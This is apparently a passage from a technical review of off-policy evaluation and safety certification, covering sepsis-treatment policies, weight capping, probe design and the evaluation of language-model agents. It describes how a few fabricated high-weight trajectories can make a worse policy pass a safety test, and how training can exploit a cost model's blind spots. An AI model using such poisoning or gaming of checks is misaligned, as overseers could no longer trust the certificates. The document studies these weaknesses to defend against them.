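In a log of 100,000 trajectories, a single trajectory with a weight of 127,500 and a return of 1 adds about 1.28 to the ordinary estimate, which is more than the whole range of the return. Such a record can arise without an attacker. If the hospital's software fills blank fields with "treatment given", a chart that a nurse forgot to complete looks like 20 consecutive uses of action 1.

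Ozisik and Thomas, in *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, measured how many fabricated trajectories it takes to break a safety test. They used a gridworld and a diabetes simulator, each with 1,500 genuine trajectories and an evaluation policy worse than the behaviour policy (0.728 against 0.797 in the gridworld, and 0.145 against 0.218 in the diabetes simulator). They then added fabricated trajectories with the largest possible weight and a return of 1, and computed Hoeffding's bound.

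With weighted importance sampling, one fabricated trajectory was enough to make the worse policy pass in both simulations. With ordinary importance sampling it took 49, or about 3% of the data. The ordinary version took more because its bound starts much lower, and Ozisik and Thomas warn against concluding that it is more robust. In the 20-decision example, Hoeffding's bound was −493, so nearly 400 bad records would each have to add 1.28 to the bound before the policy passed.

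Their remedy, an algorithm called Panacea, caps the weights. The user states how many records may be bad, k, and how far they may raise the bound, α. For ordinary importance sampling with n trajectories, the cap is

c = α / [ √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ) − √( ln(1/δ) / 2(n + k) ) + k/(n + k) ].

With 1,500 trajectories, ten bad records, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the cap is about 15. In the experiments, capping with α = 0.1 kept the ordinary version from passing the worse policy in either simulation. For the weighted version in the diabetes simulator, α = 0.01 raised the number of fabricated records needed from 1 to 65, but α = 1 gave no protection. The guarantee also fails if the user underestimates k. For a harm certificate, the analyst should cap the weighted harmless outcomes, not the weighted harms.

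These are worst cases. Most random errors fall on trajectories with tiny weights and hardly matter. Capping doesn't help with systematic errors. If the records miss one death in five, whatever the treatment, the estimated death rate will be a fifth too low however large the log is.

### Sepsis treatment

All of these errors can occur in the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The best-known system, the AI Clinician, published by Komorowski and colleagues in 2018, learned from intensive-care records how to give intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* cites an estimate that systems of this kind could lower mortality from around 13% to around 5%. Jeter and colleagues questioned whether the AI Clinician had learned optimal treatment. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues responded in *Understanding the Artificial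 Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) with further details of their work.

A drop from 13% to 5% would be an enormous benefit, so it is worth asking how little it would take to produce one by mistake. Suppose the recommendations make no difference, and 13% of patients die whatever they receive. Suppose also that at each of ten decisions doctors are 11% more likely to give the recommended treatment to a patient who will survive, because of signs the chart doesn't contain. Over ten decisions this becomes a factor of 1.11¹⁰, or 2.84. Among patients who received the recommended treatment every time, the death rate is then

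0.13 / (0.13 + 0.87 × 2.84) = 5%.

This calculation shows that a hidden influence too small for the doctors to notice could produce the whole effect. The AI Clinician's recommendations may still be useful.

Having too little relevant data is a separate difficulty. If a system recommends one treatment in each state, importance sampling gives zero weight to every patient whose doctors departed from its recommendations even once. If doctors agree with the system half the time at each of ten decisions, only about ten of 10,000 patients will have received the recommended treatment throughout, so the effective sample size is at most about ten. Even if all ten survived, the 95% upper bound on the death rate would be 26%, twice the current rate. Gottesman and colleagues' 2019 guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare, which Namkoong and colleagues cite on this point, also warn about evaluating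 policies that overlap too little with practice.

A learned model can replace the missing patients with predictions, but then the conclusion depends on the model, and it can also depend on how cautiously the analyst treats confounding. Namkoong and colleagues tested this in a sepsis simulator with 1,440 states, eight treatment combinations and up to five decisions. They compared a policy that starts antibiotics immediately with one that doesn't, when unrecorded illnesses influenced the doctors' first decision. Immediate antibiotics were better, but standard evaluation exaggerated the benefit. The true strength of the unrecorded influence, Γ, was 5. The tighter bound supported immediate antibiotics up to Γ = 5.6, while the simple bound did so only up to Γ = 1.75. An analyst who used the simple bound and suspected a Γ of 2 would therefore have called the same data inconclusive.

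The OVISS study of when to start vasopressin had far more patients, but the interval around its projected odds ratio of 0.81 accounts only for chance. If, for reasons not in the records, survivors were 23% more likely than patients who died to receive the drug at the recommended time, a rule with no effect would show the same ratio when compared with patients in general. A larger study would narrow the interval but would not make this explanation less likely.

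Ozisik and Thomas note that sepsis researchers have used training data from doctors' hand-written notes, which can contain the wrong drug or even the wrong patient's name.

### Which errors the logs can reveal

Wrong action probabilities are the easiest error to find. If the probabilities are right, the ratio π_e/π_b averages 1 at every decision, in any group of similar states. For the analyst who believed the probability was 0.6 when it was 0.5, the ratio averages 0.875. In 100,000 trajectories of 20 decisions, chance would move that average by less than 0.001. Checking single decisions works much better than checking whole trajectories, because trajectory weights vary too much.

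The log from the hospital with two kinds of doctors passes this test because action 1 makes up exactly half of it. To find the error, the analyst also has to group the decisions by earlier treatment. The error then shows up as an average ratio of 1.51 after a use of action 1.

| Error | Check on the logs | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong action probabilities | Average the ratios within groups of similar states and histories | Differences within a group |
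| Hidden causes | None; report the design sensitivity | The true Γ |
| Changed environment | Compare estimates from different periods | Changes after the last record |
| Bad records | Read the charts with the largest weights; recompute without them | Plausible errors and outcomes that nobody recorded |

Removing the trajectories with the largest weights may discard genuine rare trajectories along with fabricated ones. Ozisik and Thomas note that an analyst who doesn't know how the environment behaves can't tell the two apart, although someone with medical knowledge may recognise an impossible chart. If removing one patient's chart changes the estimate greatly, that is a good reason to refuse a certificate, even if the chart turns out to be correct.

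A check that uses only the logs cannot detect a hidden cause. Two hospitals could have identical logs, in which 5% of patients who received the recommended treatment at all ten decisions died, compared with 13% of all patients. The treatment might have saved lives in the first hospital but done nothing in the second, where doctors gave it slightly more often to patients who were going to recover. Every average, ratio and effective sample size would be the same in both, so a statistical test that certifies the policy in the first hospital would also certify it in the second.

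## Reducing the mismatch before certifying

The two hospitals with identical logs could learn whether the treatment works by giving it to some patients at random. The data from those patients can also reduce the mismatch between the behaviour policy and the evaluation policy. The alternative is to keep the old data and change the evaluation policy until the data are good evidence about it.

### Capping the new policy

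Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start with a policy π₀ that the user already accepts as safe and a new policy π that nobody has tested. They combine the two by capping the ratio π/π₀ at a number β:

π_β(a | x) ∝ min( π(a | x), β × π₀(a | x) ),

where x is the situation and ∝ means "in proportion to", so the right-hand side still needs rescaling to add up to 1. Suppose π₀ picks each of two actions half the time, π picks action 1 nine times in ten, and β is 0.5. The formula gives 0.25 for action 1 and 0.1 for action 2, so the capped policy picks action 1 about 71% of the time. A β of 0.2 gives back the safe policy, and any β of 1.8 or more leaves the new policy unchanged. An action that π₀ never takes gets probability zero, so the support condition holds automatically.

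The capped policy needs no retraining, because *rejection sampling* can produce its actions. The system draws an action from the new policy and keeps it with probability β × π₀/π, or always if that product exceeds 1. If it discards the action, it draws again. In the example, it would keep 28% of action 1 draws and all action 2 draws.

The user sets a tolerance α for the expected loss, such as the share of patients harmed, and the algorithm tries values of β from the smallest upwards. For each, it reweights the recorded losses to estimate the capped policy's risk, and adds one imaginary record with the largest possible loss and weight to allow for the next, unseen case. It chooses the last β before this total exceeds α. If even the smallest β fails, it keeps the safe policy.

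For example, suppose action 1 harms 8% of patients and action 2 harms 2%. The safe policy harms 5% and the new policy harms 7.4%. The hospital will tolerate at most 6%. With 1,000 records that divide as expected, the search stops at a β of about 0.37. At that β, the hospital would give action 1 to about 65% of patients, and the true harm rate would be 5.9%.

The cap can also apply to the total weight of a whole sequence of choices, by treating the sequence as a single action. In the 20-decision example, a policy could draw all 20 choices in advance, because the best choice never depends on earlier results. With a cap of 10, the capped policy's expected return is 0.656, compared with 0.60 for the behaviour policy and 0.68 for the uncapped one. The 100,000 logged trajectories are equivalent to about 1,600 runs of the capped policy, compared with only five runs of the uncapped one. A policy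 that chose action 1 independently 78% of the time would have the same return as the capped policy, but the log would be equivalent to only about 440 runs of it.

### What the cap guarantees

The safety test from the section on choosing a policy limits the probability of approving an inadequate policy. Conformal policy control limits the *expected* loss, averaged over cases and over the data sets the user might have collected. Suppose that for nine data sets out of ten a procedure returns a policy that harms 3% of patients, and for the tenth it returns one that harms 33%. The average is 6%, which satisfies a tolerance of 6%. But a safety test with δ = 0.05 may approve an inadequate policy for at most 5% of data sets, and this procedure returns one for 10%.

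The limit on the expected loss is also slightly above α. For losses between 0 and B, Prinster and colleagues prove that it is at most

α + max(α, B − α) × ε,

where ε measures how much the chosen β would change, in relative terms, if one record were different. With a tolerance of 6% and losses of 0 or 1, an ε of 1% raises the limit to 6.9%, and an ε of 5% raises it to 10.7%. The theorem also assumes exact weights, which are too expensive to compute over many rounds. In practice, Prinster and colleagues treat all past policies as one mixture and use the largest weight in a sample as the largest possible weight. The theorem does not cover these approximations.

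If a new policy fails a safety test, the hospital keeps its current practice. The cap instead lets the hospital use as much of the new policy as the tolerance allows. Prinster and colleagues describe this as the difference between certifying a policy and regulating it. The hospital must still know that the safe policy meets the tolerance. It must also know both policies' action probabilities, which it rarely does when the safe policy is its doctors' habits.

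Many existing methods also keep a new policy close to an old one, usually by penalising the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them. The penalty's strength doesn't correspond to a particular harm rate, so engineers have to try several settings and measure the harm each causes. Prinster and colleagues illustrate the problem with a search for the best point in a two-dimensional space, where some points violate an unknown constraint and the tolerance is 40% violations. A standard method exceeded this tolerance at all three settings of its randomness (temperatures of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1), while the capped version stayed below it each time, with a similar or slightly better reward.

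The three main experiments test different parts of the theory:

- In medical question answering, a filter removed doubtful claims from answers by the language model GPT-3.5-Turbo. Over 25 random splits of the data, the share of false claims among those it kept stayed at or below every target, and the filter kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives. This experiment sets a threshold on claims and involves no capped policy.
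- In active learning, an algorithm chose which records to learn from in three data sets, on robot arms, aircraft wings and healthcare use. The capped policy kept violations of an artificial constraint at the target of 20%, and in some cases the resulting model predicted better than one trained without the cap.
- In sequence design, a language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols, in a task that imitates the design of biological molecules. Without a cap, more than 80% of its proposals soon became infeasible. Tolerances above 60% gave slightly better final results than no cap, probably because the model wasted fewer trials.

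The last two experiments show that the cap can hold a violation rate near a chosen level while the policy keeps changing. But an infeasible sequence only wastes a trial, and a tolerance of 60% would be far too high for harm to patients. None of the experiments tests the method at the low harm rates a hospital would require, where a few records can determine β.

### Restricting who receives the treatment

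A treatment can raise the average outcome and still harm some people who receive it, as in the earlier example of recovery rates. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* limits the probability that a new person receives the treatment and does worse than they would have without it.

The method runs a separate statistical test for each person, and the policy treats someone only if the evidence against harm is strong enough. This kind of harm requires that a person would fail with the treatment and succeed without it. Nobody can observe that directly, but it cannot be more common than failure among similar treated people or success among similar untreated people. The method calibrates its tests on whichever group gives the tighter limit.

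In a randomised experiment, the guarantee holds exactly for any sample size, even if the outcome model is wrong. With ordinary records, it holds only in the limit of large samples and requires a good model of either who received the treatment or the outcomes. With such records, it also fails if there are hidden confounders, as importance sampling does.

The limit applies to the whole population, including people the policy does not treat. If a policy treats only one person in ten, it could harm half of those it treats and still satisfy a limit of 5%. A hospital using this guarantee should therefore also check how many people the policy would treat. The method covers a single decision with two possible outcomes, so it would not apply to the 20-decision example.

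### Why the best data may come from another policy

If the hospital is willing to collect new data, it doesn't have to run the evaluation policy itself. *Data-Efficient Policy Evaluation Through Behavior Policy Search* (Hanna, Thomas and colleagues, 2017) shows that running a different policy can give a more precise estimate of the evaluation policy's performance from the same number of runs.

Suppose the evaluation policy picks action 1 nine times in ten, for a return of exactly 0.1, and otherwise picks action 2, for a return of exactly 1. Its expected return is 0.19. Most of the uncertainty in a small sample comes from how many times action 2 happens to occur. If the behaviour policy instead picks action 2 with probability 0.1/0.19, or about 53%, the two possible weighted returns are

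(0.9 / 0.474) × 0.1 = 0.19 and (0.1 / 0.526) × 1 = 0.19.

A single run gives the exact answer whichever action it contains. In general, if returns are positive and the environment has no randomness, the ideal behaviour policy produces each trajectory with probability

Pr_e(τ) × R(τ) / J(π_e).

Nobody can use this formula directly, because it contains the quantity they want to estimate. Hanna and colleagues therefore start with the evaluation policy and adjust it gradually. After each batch of runs, their algorithm raises the probability of the actions taken in runs whose squared weighted return is large. The estimate uses all the runs, since each has a known weight.

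In a 4-by-4 gridworld, estimates from 100 new trajectories under the adjusted behaviour policy had a mean squared error 85% lower than on-policy testing for a partly trained policy, and 31% lower for a fully trained one, whose returns varied less. The gain was large in one of two simulated control tasks and much smaller in the other.

The method helps little when most of the variation comes from the environment. In the one-decision example with success rates of 70% and 50%, the ideal behaviour policy picks action 1 about 91% of the time instead of 90%, which lowers the variance by less than 1%. The algorithm also starts by running the evaluation policy, so it can save runs only after somebody has decided that the policy may run.

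### Adding a few chosen runs to an old log

A hospital with a large log does not need new data about what the log already covers. Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, combine the existing log with a limited number of new runs, which they call probes. They choose the probe policy to minimise

Ψ = Σ d_e(s, a)² / q(s, a),

where d_e is the evaluation policy's state-action occupancy and q is the occupancy in the log and probes together. This is one plus the chi-squared divergence, with occupancies in place of trajectory probabilities.

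Suppose the evaluation policy uses two actions equally often, and a log of 900 records contains only action 1. If the hospital collects 100 probes by running the evaluation policy, about 50 of them repeat action 1, Ψ is 5.3, and the 1,000 records are equivalent to about 190 runs of the evaluation policy. If every probe uses action 2 instead, Ψ is 2.8 and the records are equivalent to about 360 runs.

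With sequences of decisions, a probe can reach a state only by going through the states that lead to it. A hospital that wants to learn about the tenth dose has to give the first nine. Li, Bi and Ding express this constraint as balance equations, in which the time spent in each state (its occupancy) must equal the arrivals from the starting distribution and from other states. The resulting problem has no misleading local optima, so a standard solver can find the best probe policy. The true occupancies are unknown, so their algorithm estimates them from the data, then runs the probes in three equal batches, updating the estimates after each.

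The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error of the estimated value with the designed probes, with random probes, and when running the evaluation policy. The "log only" column gives the error when using estimated occupancy ratios without any probes.

| Task | Logged runs | Probes | Log only | Random probes | Evaluation policy | Designed probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld (true value 3.0) | 500 | 10 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
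| Gridworld | 200 | 100 | 2.8 | 1.3 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| LunarLander (true value about 14) | 5,000 | 50 | 12.5 | 12.1 | 9.6 | 5.8 |
| Driving | 1,000 | 50 | 0.038 | 0.031 | 0.023 | 0.011 |
| Driving | 500 | 100 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0.016 | 0.017 |

In LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft has to land. The evaluation policy sometimes fires a side engine near the ground, which makes the spacecraft drift sideways into low-altitude states that the logs rarely contain. The driving task uses Waymo recordings of real traffic, each about nine seconds long. The logs come from human drivers, the evaluation policy is a trained driving program, and the reward is a penalty for leaving the road or hitting something. All the driving probes ran in a simulator.

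In the gridworld, designed probes helped most when there were few of them. Ten designed probes reduced the error far more than the 500 logged runs could, because the logged policy rarely visited the part of the grid that mattered. With 100 probes or more, running the evaluation policy did about as well. In LunarLander, with 2,000 logged runs and 200 probes, the designed probes still had a lower error (2.5) than running the evaluation policy (7.6). In the driving task with 1,000 logged runs, the designed probes had their largest advantage at 50 probes and almost none at 200.

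These are estimation errors, but a certificate needs a confidence bound. The estimator can be biased because it relies on estimated occupancies, and its theoretical error bound contains quantities the auditor does not know. However, the auditor sets the probes' action probabilities and can record them exactly, so ordinary importance weights on the probes are correct, and the betting bounds described earlier remain valid even when later probes depend on earlier results. Randomizing with known probabilities also prevents hidden factors from influencing which treatment a patient in the probe group receives, provided the doctors follow the assignments.

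### Deploying in stages

Staged deployment changes the policy and the data together. As in Daedalus, the hospital certifies a policy close to current practice, runs it, and uses the new records to test a policy slightly further away. Thomas and colleagues took a similar step at the end of the advertising test described earlier, when they ran the new policy and recomputed its bound.

The next table applies this to the 20-decision example, with 80,000 fresh test trajectories at each stage. The bounds are average 95% t-test bounds, calculated from the true variances.

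| Probability of action 1 in the data | Probability in the policy tested | Trajectories are worth | Return of the policy in use | Lower bound for the policy tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 3,100 runs | 0.600 | 0.622 |
| 0.71 | 0.90 | 3,200 runs | 0.642 | 0.660 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 9,700 runs | 0.680 | 0.689 |

At each stage, the bound for the next policy is above the true return of the policy in use. Three stages reach the best policy with 240,000 test trajectories, whereas certifying it directly from the original logs would take about 140 million. The drawback is time, because each stage must finish before the next starts. The error probabilities also add up, to as much as 15% for three tests at 5% each.

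In *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow*, Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025) work out how large such steps can be. Their algorithm limits each change to a policy so that the expected costs stay below their thresholds, and they calculate how many runs it needs to do this with a chosen confidence. This guarantee applies to each update separately. The algorithm can reuse runs from earlier policies and recover if a policy has become slightly unsafe. They tested it on a navigation task and on balancing a simulated pole.

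A hospital can also stage the deployment by number of patients. If it randomly assigns one patient in a hundred to the new policy for their whole treatment, no trajectory in the combined data can have a weight above 100, however many decisions it contains. This solves the problem of long horizons without any assumption about the states. But it exposes those patients to the full new policy, while the stages in the table expose many more patients to smaller changes.

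### The risk in the probes themselves

Off-policy evaluation is meant to avoid running untested policies. Probes seem to defeat this purpose, because they are most valuable in the situations the logs cover least, where nobody knows what will happen. Li, Bi and Ding's criterion has no term for the harm a probe might do. The problem is worse in behaviour policy search. If the return is 1 for a harm and 0 otherwise, the ideal behaviour policy causes the harm in every run. Hanna and colleagues' algorithm uses the square of the weighted return, so a rare loss of 50 raises an action's probability as much as a rare gain of 50.

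One reply is to run the probes in a simulator, as in the driving study, but this requires an accurate simulator, which is hard to build for patients. It is safer to design the probes in a simulator and then run them in the real environment. The importance weights do not depend on the simulator, so its errors make the estimate less precise without biasing it. However, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Data-Collection Policy Learning for Low-Variance Online Policy Evaluation*, point out that a data-collection policy tuned in a simulator may have high variance in reality and so require more real runs. They instead tune the policy against the worst environment within a user-specified range. In their experiments, this made the policy less sensitive to differences between the simulator and the real environment.

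Another way to reduce the risk of testing the new policy is to have a doctor watch each trial run, who can stop it before a patient comes to harm. The records then describe the policy and the doctor together, and they don't show how the stopped runs would have ended. Counting every stopped run as a harm keeps the upper bound on the new policy's harm rate conservative, but the bound may be much too high.

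The strongest reply is that very few probes may be enough. In the earlier example of missing support, 2% of the evaluation policy's actions never occurred in the logs, and the other 98% caused harm 0.1% of the time. The worst-case harm rate was 2.098%, against a limit of 0.5%. Suppose the hospital gives the unlogged actions to 14 patients for whom the evaluation policy would choose them, and none of them comes to harm. The 95% upper bound on the harm rate of those actions is then 19%, and the worst case for the whole policy falls to

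0.098% + 2% × 19% = 0.48%,

which is below the limit. (This treats the 0.1% as known exactly.) Running the evaluation policy itself would take about 700 patients to produce 14 uses of those actions.

However, if the unlogged actions harm one patient in five, those 14 probes would be expected to harm about three people. Fixing the number of probes in advance limits how many patients can be harmed, but it doesn't make the risk acceptable to the patients who take it. Deciding whether the risk is acceptable requires the same consent and medical review as any other trial, and a statistical criterion such as Ψ cannot replace them.

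If the doctors would not try the unlogged actions on anyone, the hospital can instead cap the policy so that it never takes them. The capped policy's harm rate would be about 0.1%, if the remaining actions are as safe as they are in the logs. The hospital gives up any benefit the unlogged actions might have had, but this loss will often be small because the evaluation policy takes them only 2% of the time.

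## Language models and agents

A language model is a policy. Given a text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and software draws one token at a time. The state is everything in the model's context: the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and any results from tools. The action is the response or, for an agent that works in a loop, the next command. Changing the instructions, tools or sampling settings changes the probabilities, so the policy includes these as well as the model. The behaviour policy is usually an older model that produced the logs, and the evaluation policy is a newer one whose behaviour the developer wants to predict before anyone uses it.

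### How small differences add up over a response

The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For a prompt x and a response y of L tokens, the importance weight is therefore

w = [π_new(y₁ | x) / π_old(y₁ | x)] × … × [π_new(y_L | x, y₁, …, y_{L−1}) / π_old(y_L | x, y₁, …, y_{L−1})].

Some researchers treat the whole response as one action. That reduces the horizon to 1, but the weight is still this product.

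Suppose the new model diverges from the old one by 0.01 nats per token, meaning that the logarithm of the ratio averages 0.01 over the new model's responses. This is a small difference. If every token were a choice between two words, it would correspond to the old model picking one of them 50% of the time and the new model 57%. Over 1,000 tokens, the total divergence D is 10 nats. By Chatterjee and Diaconis's result that importance sampling needs about e^D samples, the log must contain on the order of

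e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000

responses for each one that is effectively usable for the comparison. The figure is rough. In the two-word example, the typical variation in the log weight is about 4.4, a factor of 80 in either direction, so the requirement lies somewhere between 270 and 1.8 million.

The same models would need only about three responses at 100 tokens, but about 5 × 10²¹ at 5,000 tokens, a length an agent can easily produce in one task.

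If a divergence penalty during fine-tuning keeps the total divergence to 3 nats per response, about 20 logged responses would be enough. Importance sampling can therefore be practical for a light adjustment to an existing model, but it is much less likely to work for a new model trained from scratch.

### Why free text strains the support condition

Sampling settings can break the support condition, even though a language model normally gives every token some positive probability. At a *temperature* of zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so only one response to a given prompt has positive probability. Other common settings exclude all but the most likely tokens.

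Without such settings, the probabilities are positive but often negligible. Importance weights depend on exact wording, so "Yes, that's right" and "Correct" count as different actions, even though a user would treat them as the same answer. A log of a million responses may contain none that the new model would be at all likely to write word for word.

If the old model could not write working malicious code and the new one can, the log contains no examples of the harm that the developer most needs to measure. Importance sampling would then estimate the rate of that harm as zero, as in the earlier example of unlogged treatments.

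Developers have access to their own models' probabilities, but outside evaluators often use an interface that returns only text, so they can't compute the importance weights.

### Switching models in the middle of a task

Some systems save money by sending each step of an agent's work to the cheapest model that can handle it. Researchers often evaluate these systems by replaying logs, assuming that the rest of a recorded run would have been the same if another model had taken over. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) tested this assumption by switching models partway through runs.

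The agents had to fix bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems in open-source software, with up to 50 commands. They used two Qwen3 models, one with 4 billion parameters and one with 14 billion. Both models were quantised, meaning their parameters were stored at reduced numerical precision to save memory, and both ran at temperature zero.

One model worked on a task until it finished. Gonuguntla then went back to a point 30% or 70% of the way through, rebuilt the environment by re-running the recorded commands, restored the message history and let the other model continue. In a control run, the original model continued from the same point. The experiment switched models in both directions under three sets of conditions, with 30 tasks in each of the six combinations and about 900 runs in total. Only one of the 11,702 re-run commands gave a different return code, so faulty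 reconstruction does not explain the results.

After an early switch, the new model's first command differed from the recorded one in 74% of runs when the larger model took over (35% in the control) and 77% when the smaller one did (6% in the control). The next table gives two measures of what happened later. Edit distance is 0 if all the remaining commands match the log and 1 if none do. A replayed state is valid if it comes before the first difference.

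| Switch | Point in the run | Edit distance, switch | Edit distance, control | Valid states, switch | Valid states, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small to large | 30% | 0.94 | 0.67 | 3.2% | 27.3% |
| Small to large | 70% | 0.75 | 0.49 | 34.4% | 62.7% |
| Large to small | 30% | 0.90 | 0.23 | 8.0% | 73.8% |
| Large to small | 70% | 0.61 | 0.16 | 39.4% | 85.8% |

The controls are essential because two runs of the same random policy can differ in every command while all their importance weights equal 1. A difference from the log is therefore evidence of a mismatch between policies only to the extent that it exceeds the difference in the control. This excess is clearest when the smaller model takes over, because the larger model mostly repeated its own commands.

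At temperature zero, the smaller model should in theory give one command a probability of 1, but in 35% of early controls it began with a different command. Gonuguntla attributes this to the software and number format used to run the model. This is also a problem for importance sampling, because a log that recorded the probability as 1 would be wrong.

If both models had been perfectly deterministic, importance sampling would have given zero weight to every run that departed from the log, as all but two of the 178 early switches did.

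Gonuguntla also checked whether replay could predict success. For each switch to a second model, the prediction was the result of that model's own logged run on the same task. These predictions were right 97–100% of the time, but only because nearly every run failed. They missed three successes and predicted two that didn't happen, so they were wrong in all five cases where either the prediction or the result was a success. Always guessing "failure" would have been right in two of those five.

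Switching changed the result only five times, compared with never in 359 control runs, and those five changes involved only three tasks. If switching made no difference, all three tasks would still show changes only in the switching runs about one time in eight. The models also solved only 0–3% of the tasks on their own. The evidence that commands diverge is therefore much stronger than the evidence about outcomes. More capable agents might reach the same fix by different commands, and the divergence would then matter less to someone who cares only about the result.

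The experiment also tests replay without any correction for the mismatch. Gonuguntla leaves importance sampling and doubly robust estimation to future work and notes that long runs and unlimited text are obstacles to both.

### Letting the new agent act in a learned environment

Off-policy evaluation can avoid importance weights by using a learned model of the environment. In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) train such a model on logged runs, then let the new agent act inside it. Their method turns each observation, such as a web page, into a list of numbers. It generates the next list by *diffusion*, which starts from random noise and removes it in stages, so it produces the whole observation at once instead of token by token. An adapter converts the list into something the agent can read, the agent chooses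 an action, and another component predicts the reward.

The method also steers observations towards those that make the new agent's later actions more probable. This is questionable, because a real web page does not depend on which model clicked the link. That is why the environment's probabilities cancel out of an importance weight.

Liu and colleagues claim that, with a perfect model and full-strength steering, their formula gives the new agent's trajectories exactly, but the proof in their appendix leaves out a factor. The formula multiplies the probability of a logged trajectory by the new policy's action probabilities without dividing by the old policy's. Suppose the old policy chose action 1 nine times in ten and the new one chooses each of two actions half the time. For a single decision, the formula gives action 1 a probability of nine in ten, the same as under the old policy. In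 the simulation, the agent picks its own actions, so the error affects only the observations. If the formula included this division, the steering term would average exactly 1 and disappear.

The case for steering is therefore empirical. In a shopping-task test with one random seed, removing steering lowered the rank correlation between estimated and true performance from 0.90 to 0.30.

The main experiments used four simulated tasks: answering questions, doing science exercises, handling household objects and shopping. They varied policy quality by replacing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of an agent's actions with random ones. Across six comparisons, the rank correlation between the method's estimates and true performance averaged 0.82 and was never below 0.67. Weighted importance sampling averaged 0.48, fitted Q evaluation 0.10, doubly robust estimation −0.15 and ordinary importance sampling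 −0.61. With half of the actions random, the log trajectory weights reached 18 to 35 nats, depending on the task, so ordinary importance sampling could be expected to fail.

Five of the six comparisons ranked only five policies, and the 95% interval for one of these comparisons ran from −0.91 to 1.00. Ranking agents by how many of their actions are random is also easier than ranking two good agents.

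A correct ranking is not enough for a safety certificate. If three agents succeed 30%, 20% and 10% of the time and the simulator estimates 90%, 80% and 70%, the rank correlation is perfect, but all three would wrongly pass a 60% threshold. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they measure ranking rather than the accuracy of the estimated success rates, and they give no overall error bound.

### Reusing human ratings of an older model

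For a single response, the developer doesn't need to simulate anything. They can run the new model on stored prompts and keep the answers away from users. The expensive part is having people rate them. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, therefore combine human ratings of an old model's responses with unrated responses from the new one. Another language model, the judge, scores both sets. The estimate is

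Ĵ = (average judge score of the new responses) + Σ w_i × (human rating_i − judge score_i),

where the sum runs over the old responses. The sum corrects the judge's errors, with more weight on old responses that resemble the new model's.

The weights come from *optimal transport*, which turns one distribution into another by moving probability the least total distance. An embedding model first maps each prompt and response to a point in space, with similar meanings close together. The method then chooses the weights that minimise the total distance between the rated responses and the new ones. Without the smoothing used to speed up the calculation, each new response's share of the weight would go to the nearest rated response.

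For example, suppose the judge is accurate on short answers but scores long ones 0.2 too high. The old model wrote long answers 10% of the time, and the new one writes them 70% of the time. If the new responses have an average judge score of 0.80, an unweighted correction lowers it by 0.02, to 0.78. The weighted correction lowers it by 0.14, to the correct value of 0.66.

This weakens the support condition, since the old model needs to have written something similar in meaning, not the same words. But it also assumes that the judge makes similar errors on responses that are close together. Liu and colleagues trained their own encoder because two texts that differ only by a "not" can be close in an ordinary embedding and have very different consequences. The same is true of two responses that recommend 5 mg and 50 mg of a drug. If 5 mg is the correct dose and the judge misses the extra zero,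 a rating of the 5 mg response won't reveal the error.

Xiang and colleagues tested the method on existing human preferences, where a model's value is the share of comparisons it wins. The table shows the average error over ten repetitions, using a judge that combined several small models.

| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTROPE | 0.049 | 0.010 | 0.103 |
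| Unweighted correction | 0.086 | 0.075 | 0.139 |
| Doubly robust, estimated weights | 0.088 | 0.065 | 0.125 |
| Importance sampling, estimated weights | 0.414 | 0.272 | 0.273 |
| A much larger judge, no correction | 0.153 | 0.228 | 0.159 |

OTROPE had the lowest average error in every column, although its error for Claude varied widely between repetitions (a standard deviation of 0.077). The choice of embedding also mattered, and nobody could know in advance which would do better. Replacing the embedding model with simple word counts raised the error for GPT-4 from 0.029 to 0.114 with a judge based on majority voting, but lowered it from 0.049 to 0.013 with the judge in the table.

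Xiang and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true value, but the guaranteed rate can be slow. If the responses effectively vary in ten dimensions, halving the part of the error bound that depends on human ratings takes about 1,000 times as many ratings. The paper gives no confidence bound, and its method covers only single responses, so it cannot yet support a certificate for an agent.

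### Testing the new model's own responses

With an automatic measure of harm, the safety test does not need old responses. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. Their method, HC-RLHF, applies the Seldonian framework to language models. They use human comparisons of pairs of responses to train a reward model, which scores helpfulness, and a cost model, C, which scores harmfulness. They then train the new model to be helpful while keeping a pessimistic estimate of its cost below a limit τ.

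The safety test uses prompts held back from training. The quantity it has to bound is

g = E[ C(x, y) ] − τ,

where x is a prompt and y is a response *from the new model*. A t-test gives an upper bound on g, and the algorithm returns the new model only if that bound is at most zero. The paper's summary of the algorithm does not show where the responses come from, but the proof works only if the new model writes them. If the test used responses already in the data set, it would measure the safety of whichever models wrote those.

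Since the new model writes the responses, there are no importance weights and no loss of effective sample size. The per-token calculation therefore no longer matters, however different the new model is from the old one. With 4,000 test prompts and δ = 0.1, the allowance for chance is only 2% of the standard deviation of the cost scores.

For language models, the mismatch arises in the prompts and the cost model. The guarantee assumes that users will send the same mixture of prompts as in the test. Chittepu and colleagues note that harmful requests could become more common, or that people could rephrase them to avoid detection. The cost model was trained on a preference data set published in 2023, before any of the three language models in the experiments existed. It has to score responses unlike those in its training data, and training rewards the new model for producing responses with low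 cost scores, including any that the cost model scores too low.

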